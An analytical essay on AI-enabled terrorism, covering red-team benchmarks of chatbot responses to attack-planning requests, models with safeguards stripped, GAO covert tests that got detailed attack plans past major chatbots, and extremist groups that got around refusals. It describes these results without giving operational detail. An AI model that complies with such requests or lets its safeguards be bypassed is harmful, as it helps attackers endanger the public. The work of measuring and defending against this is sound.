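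Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax's model close behind. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Falcon3's ranking shows that an open-weight model can be good at refusing harmful requests as released, but the tests included only four closed models, too few to establish how the two groups compare on average.

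With only about 90 answers per model, chance could also affect the results considerably. For a model with an uplift rate of 32%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 90), or nearly plus or minus 10 percentage points. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 42%, so two models a few points apart could easily swap ranks in a second run. The real margin is probably wider, because the formula treats the answers as independent and many respond to the same request with a different stated purpose. If all the models received identical prompts, comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests. Small differences in rank still mean little, but the gap between the stripped models and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

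A separate investigation provides a partial check on the results at the top of the table. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Euronews (2026) reported that they analysed more than 700 answers and that most of the chatbots failed to block requests for operational details, even when the user claimed to be a minor. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Claude discouraged it in 76% of cases, which implies an average of about 5% for the others. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time.

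The 75% and the pilot's 32% are compatible because the two teams counted different things. ChatGPT, for instance, offered campus maps to a user asking about school violence. That is help with a plan, but it probably wouldn't count as uplift because anyone can find a campus map with a search. The teams used different prompts and standards, and both found Claude among the safest models, which is better evidence than either ranking alone. Their results are much weaker evidence for the order of the other models.

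Another benchmark, still in development, is meant to test how a model behaves when someone talks to it for hours, which neither rate measures. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* explains how the benchmark's developers simulate a user who is vulnerable to radicalisation, let the conversation run and score all of it against a rubric. An expert panel checks that the scenarios are realistic. The benchmark could catch a chatbot that refuses at first but complies later, which a single-question test can't do. Tech Against Terrorism plans to add longer conversations to its own benchmark.

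### The October run

In the second, much larger run, Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's safety benchmark.

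The October figure can't be compared with July's to show a trend. The July pilot reported the share of answers that gave uplift, while the October run reported the share of models that failed, and a model can fail even if it refuses nearly every request.

A hypothetical example shows how strict it is to fail a model for a single complete answer. Suppose a model wrongly gives a complete answer to 0.3% of mass-casualty prompts, and each answer is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through 300 prompts safely is 0.997^300, or about 41%, so it fails about 59% of the time. The same model would fail about 26% of the time with 100 prompts and 95% of the time with 1,000. The share of models that fail therefore depends on the length of the test as well as on the models.

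Grading errors build up in the same way. If a grader mistook three harmless answers in a thousand for complete and specific ones, a model that never gave a dangerous answer would also fail 59% of the time over 300 prompts. Under this rule, someone needs to check each failing answer by hand.

There is still a good case for the rule, because one complete answer about killing many people may be all an attacker needs, and a popular model receives far more than 300 questions. A model that refused 299 requests and fully answered one would have a refusal rate of 99.7%, so an average can make such an answer easy to miss. The rule works well as a safety standard, but "three in five failed" is a poor description of how models usually behave, because the rule groups a model that gave one full answer with one that refuses nothing.

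The result also depends on how many stripped models were in the sample. *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) and *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) both report that all the stripped models failed, but neither gives their number. If 30 of 130 models had been stripped, for example, an overall failure rate of 60% would mean a rate of 48% among the other 100.

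### Stripped models

The two stripped models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The October run also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The ordinary version scored 97 out of 100 and a stripped version about 3. The Express Tribune reports that the ordinary version refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the stripped one answered them in detail.

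This is the clearest result from either run. Models from different companies differ in training, size and knowledge, but these two versions started as the same model, and a fall of 94 points is much too large to be explained by a handful of questions or a lenient grader. A high score for an open-weight model therefore applies only to the version its developer released. However, the score doesn't measure how good the stripped version's answers were. A small model may answer readily but give bad advice, and Hadley acknowledges that stripping can damage a model's performance.

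Stripped models are also easy to find. In late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories (project pages with files to download) advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Several repositories can hold copies of the same model, so the number of distinct models may be much lower. The count relies on the pages' own claims and doesn't show how many people downloaded the files or why. The researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they had tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

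Hugging Face replied that it regularly moderates content that breaks its policies, and warned that some of the report's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta replied that its models go through safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal uses. The ordinary Llama's score of 97 is consistent with Meta's statement about safety evaluations. Its policies offer little protection against a stripped copy, because Meta can't switch off a model running on someone else's computer.

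## Does AI change the terrorist threat? The dispute and its evidence

A model that answers dangerous questions adds to the threat only if people planning attacks ask those questions and gain something from the answers. In May 2026 Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued that analysts often overstate the risk. Hadley replied that summer that he agreed with nearly all of their reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

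### The sceptical case

The Coventry researchers start from the idea of an "affordance", meaning what a tool lets a particular person do, whatever its designer intended. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found that a pocket timer sold to remind motorists about parking meters was cheap and reliable enough to use in its bombs. Terrorists can find inventive uses for ordinary objects, but they rarely work with cutting-edge science.

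The researchers accept that chatbots are cheap and easy to get, at least where people have internet access (only 13% of people in Chad did in 2025), and that AI speeds up translation, writing and research on targets. But terrorists could already study a building from a laptop, so AI speeds up that research without giving them a new ability. Chemical and biological weapons still require great skill. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into them in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to demonstrate a serious capability.

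Sceptics also doubt AI's power to persuade, because radicalisation usually involves other people and most users ignore most of what they see online. AI lets everyone else publish more too, which makes it harder for extremists to get attention.

Past alarms make them even more cautious. Politicians warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and then of terrorists attacking through computer networks. By 2026, researchers still couldn't confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers were using knives and vehicles. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but much slower to adopt new weapons.

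Other assessments broadly agree. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank. It found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed", though most of those reports date from 2025, so they miss the latest cases. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", but it quotes the Coventry article, so it isn't fully independent. Broekaert and Clarke also reject the assumption that a new technology must transform terrorism.

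The sceptics' argument is strongest against predictions that AI will suddenly transform terrorism. Their case that terrorists make little use of AI is weaker, because people planning attacks try not to leave evidence. The sceptics also acknowledge that nobody has tested the frameworks they use to judge which technologies terrorists will choose.

### Hadley's reply

Hadley argues that a stripped model meets the sceptics' own criteria because it is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and can be used unobserved on a private computer. If terrorists prefer convenient tools, he reasons, they have every reason to prefer a stripped model.

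The reply is persuasive about small models, but it treats privacy, low cost and good advice as if one model already offered all three. A small stripped model is private and cheap, but its advice may be poor. Hadley himself says that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, is too large to run on home hardware. Someone could offer a stripped version online, but users would then depend on a provider that could watch or disconnect them. The gap between small and large models will narrow if small models keep improving.

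He also objects to the idea that AI matters only if it supplies one decisive piece of information. For someone radicalising alone, a model might remove a doubt, refine the reasons for choosing a target or treat the plan as serious. He argues that such nudges add up over a long conversation. In 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Chail had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about a plan to kill the Queen. The case shows that such conversations happen, but not whether Chail would have stayed at home without one. Chatbots can also discourage violence, as some models did in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests.

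### Does AI give more than a search engine?

The CT-AI Benchmark is direct evidence that models can provide text that a web search doesn't, since about a third of the answers in its pilot did so. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since run its own covert tests. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop the investigators from developing detailed attack plans. Claude had been among the safest models in the pilot, so a high ranking doesn't mean that a model will stop a determined user.

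But even if a plan looks viable to an investigator, someone still has to obtain the materials, carry it out without a serious mistake and avoid the police. An AI's answer may sound confident but leave out the step that an amateur gets wrong, and the amateur may not notice the omission.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial, tested whether AI closes this gap between reading and doing. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

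This trial is better evidence of what people can do than any score for a written answer. It counts against the claim that those models could turn a typical beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but it doesn't establish that they gave no help, because a trial of this size could miss a real improvement if few people complete the work. For example, if 5 of 76 people finished without AI and 10 of 77 finished with it, the success rate would roughly double, from 6.6% to 13%, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

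The result applies best to other tasks that depend on practised manual skill. It is much weaker evidence about scheduling, choosing between options or avoiding attention, where a written answer may be most of what someone needs. Even there, AI may add little to a simple attack that a person could plan alone. It could matter more for tasks hard enough to require advice but not years of practice. The trial also tested beginners, and an experienced bomb-maker might gain more from the same answer.

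Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the trial's reassuring result doesn't establish the limits of current ones. A newer model still can't give a beginner manual skill, but it may be better at diagnosing a mistake from a vague description.

A larger trial with current models could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could give people harmless tasks requiring similar skills, then compare groups using only a search engine, an ordinary chatbot or a model with its safeguards removed. They would need to include people with relevant experience and measure how many tasks participants finished rather than how good their answers were. Planning would need separate trials, since laboratory results wouldn't show whether AI helps with it.

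### Do terrorists use AI, and does it affect the outcome?

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley describes these as real plots or attacks. The tracker covers "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", according to the launch statement reproduced by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), so it could include a mass shooting with no political aim. The total therefore isn't a count of terrorist attacks, though the broad scope is defensible because Lecerf and colleagues found that the boundaries between ideologies are blurring.

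Tech Against Terrorism told McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The AI Incident Database records another case, in which Israeli prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with attempting to attack police officers after consulting ChatGPT. Advice might have mattered in the New Delhi case because bomb-making is a technical problem, but an attack on officers at a local police station may need no technical advice.

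Neither case shows what would have happened without the chatbot. If an attacker asks a chatbot for a train timetable, then travels to a city and kills ten people, all ten deaths are linked to AI use, even though the attacker could have found the timetable elsewhere. If the chatbot's advice instead made a failed device work, it would have contributed to every death. The figure of 70 would include deaths of both kinds, so it isn't an estimate of deaths that AI caused.

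The tracker could also miss many cases because it relies on public information. Hadley points out that prosecutions lag behind conduct by months or years and omit anyone who is never charged. A rising total also wouldn't prove that AI is making terrorism worse, because as chatbots become as ordinary as search engines, more attackers will use them even if the number and severity of attacks stay the same. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a rise in plots involving AI, and the same caution applies to it.

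A narrower review supports the finding that some plotters use these tools. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from October 2026, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It analyses twelve violent plots with chatbot support and excludes propaganda. Its total is lower partly because of this scope, so it doesn't contradict the tracker. Many cases may appear in both, so adding the totals could count them twice.

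The most detailed account of a terrorist organisation using AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. They said both factions had set up specialist AI units, which paid for subscriptions and passed answers to commanders. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* recounts that foreign jihadists had trained selected leaders to use the tools. Most ordinary fighters couldn't use them directly.

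The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and review operations. One said the group had learned from AI to send 20 fighters on some missions where it would previously have sent 200. Others described more powerful explosions. The models sometimes refused, but trained users found ways around this.

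These accounts seriously weaken the claim that operational use is mostly hypothetical. The sceptics had cited an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, which suggested that jihadists weren't using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. The specialist units make low internet access less of an obstacle, since one connected team can serve many fighters. But HSToday reports that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Commanders might have changed tactics without AI, because the former fighter who praised smaller missions also recalled losing 60 men on a large one.

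Extremists' enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence that it works for them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how the Islamic State-aligned faction used AI advice to copy a motorcycle jump from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and 27 people can't represent every fighter. Still, Juelich spoke to many of them more than once, and people from rival factions described similar arrangements. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, which may instead be the period the members were describing. Either way, much of the testimony concerns older models,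 and the study didn't test whether the group's methods would get past current guardrails.

The Nigerian evidence supports Hadley's concern about operational help more than his argument about stripped models. The former members named only mainstream products, and in October Tech Against Terrorism reported only one extremist use of the stripped models it had tested, which was a chatbot. The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremists online, has reported that one user in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to be researching an attack with an "uncensored" AI.

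Private use would be hard to detect, so its absence from public evidence is only mildly reassuring. Police could learn more by checking seized computers for models with their safeguards removed and publishing how many they find. To find out whether AI affects attacks, researchers would need chat records from a large set of cases and a comparison group of similar plots without AI. They could then check whether the AI's answers gave the plotter new information, whether the plotter acted on it, and whether plots involving AI got further or did more damage than the others.

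### What should governments and companies do?

Hadley wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category before they release a model. Specialists would build the tests, and the results would be public. He notes that a US executive order of June 2026 called for a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, but he sees no plans for an equivalent on terrorism.

However, his claim that models' willingness to help terrorists is "almost entirely unmeasured" goes too far. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that developers and government institutes already treat AI-enabled cyber, biological and chemical terrorism as a credible concern. A separate category would fill a gap in the coverage of ordinary attack planning but partly duplicate existing reviews. Publishing every prompt would let developers train models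 to pass the test, so evaluators would do better to publish their methods and scores and keep many of the prompts private.

Juelich's findings also suggest testing guardrails against trained groups that share methods and keep returning, which she calls for in remarks quoted by HSToday. Testing how guardrails handle people radicalising alone requires a different approach, using long conversations like those already in development.

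A report by VOX-Pol researchers and the Christchurch Call Foundation is also based on the need to distinguish between users. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), by Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, explains that the report compares how four categories of threat actor exploit a range of AI tools. This approach makes it harder to justify a single set of safeguards by citing the most alarming case, and gives policymakers a reason to ask which tool a proposed rule would affect and for which users.

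For open-weight models, Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own guardrails before release and publish the results. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be proportionate. The UK and US institutes have shown that outsiders can evaluate a major open model quickly. They published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, four days before its weights became available.

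But Hadley also believes that guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model. If so, every highly capable one would fail his test, and the proposal would in effect limit how capable open-weight models could be. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in Tech Against Terrorism (2026) that "we are not arguing for a ban on open models". The two would be compatible if developers could make refusal inseparable from a model's useful abilities, but Hadley says no developer has convincingly demonstrated this.

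He accepts that open models are very valuable. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and countries without a leading AI company can run capable systems under their own laws. Restricting a release denies everyone these benefits, while the gain in safety depends on how much the new model adds to what people can already download. A sensible test would therefore compare a stripped version of the new model with the best stripped models already available, as well as with a search engine.

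Hadley's remaining proposal would place duties on the companies between a developer and a user. Model repositories would have responsibilities for what they distribute, and companies that rent out computing power would make proportionate checks on customers running stripped models at scale. The checks could work for very large models, which have the greatest potential capability, because few individuals own the hardware to run them. They wouldn't reach someone running a small model at home. Some customers also use stripped models for legitimate research, and checking what they run could expose private work. The details of any rule should therefore address Hugging Face's warning about harm to open research.

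Closed models need attention too. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooting that the perpetrator allegedly used ChatGPT to plan. OpenAI's safety team had recommended action, but the company did not contact local police. Being able to see a conversation is of little use to a provider without clear rules on when to report it, and those rules must also protect people who ask about violence for innocent reasons.

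Policymakers could judge these proposals by their effects. Pre-release testing would be working if models gave fewer dangerous answers without refusing many more legitimate requests. Duties on hosts would need to produce a lasting fall in access to capable models stripped of their safeguards. Removing some pages would not be enough if they soon reappeared elsewhere.

### Does catastrophic-risk work take money from present harms?

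Hadley complains that a small group of funders steers AI safety money to catastrophic and existential risks, such as a system escaping human control. He considers those scenarios very unlikely and says they draw budgets away from fraud, child sexual abuse and help for violent people. The sceptics make nearly the same argument about AI-enabled terrorism, warning that money spent on it is unavailable for other counter-terrorism work. If a harm being hypothetical is a reason to spend less on it, Hadley has to explain why that doesn't also apply to stripped models that terrorists don't yet appear to use.

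Decisions about where to spend money should consider how severe a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, far more than the 70 deaths in the tracker. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss falls to ten. The case for spending therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure directly, and many researchers think it is much higher than Hadley does.

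The two kinds of work also overlap. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, brought together UN officials, developers and counter-terrorism experts in September 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), also published through FAR.AI, addresses one of the present harms Hadley worries about. It tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects including radicalisation. GPT and Claude almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

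His claim that the safety community has largely ignored the removal of guardrails is also hard to reconcile with his own references, which include studies by AI safety researchers showing that removal is possible, and a 2026 paper testing defences against it. Those studies don't solve the problem, and he may be right that it gets too little money. But guardrails that survived tampering would help against both a lone attacker and a biological catastrophe, so funding work on one threat needn't take money from the other.

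Hadley offers no breakdown of spending to show that money moved. Grant records could show how much funders give to each kind of work and whether specialists in present harms lose grants when catastrophic-risk budgets grow. Some donors who fund work on extinction risks might otherwise give to global health or another cause, not to counter-terrorism.
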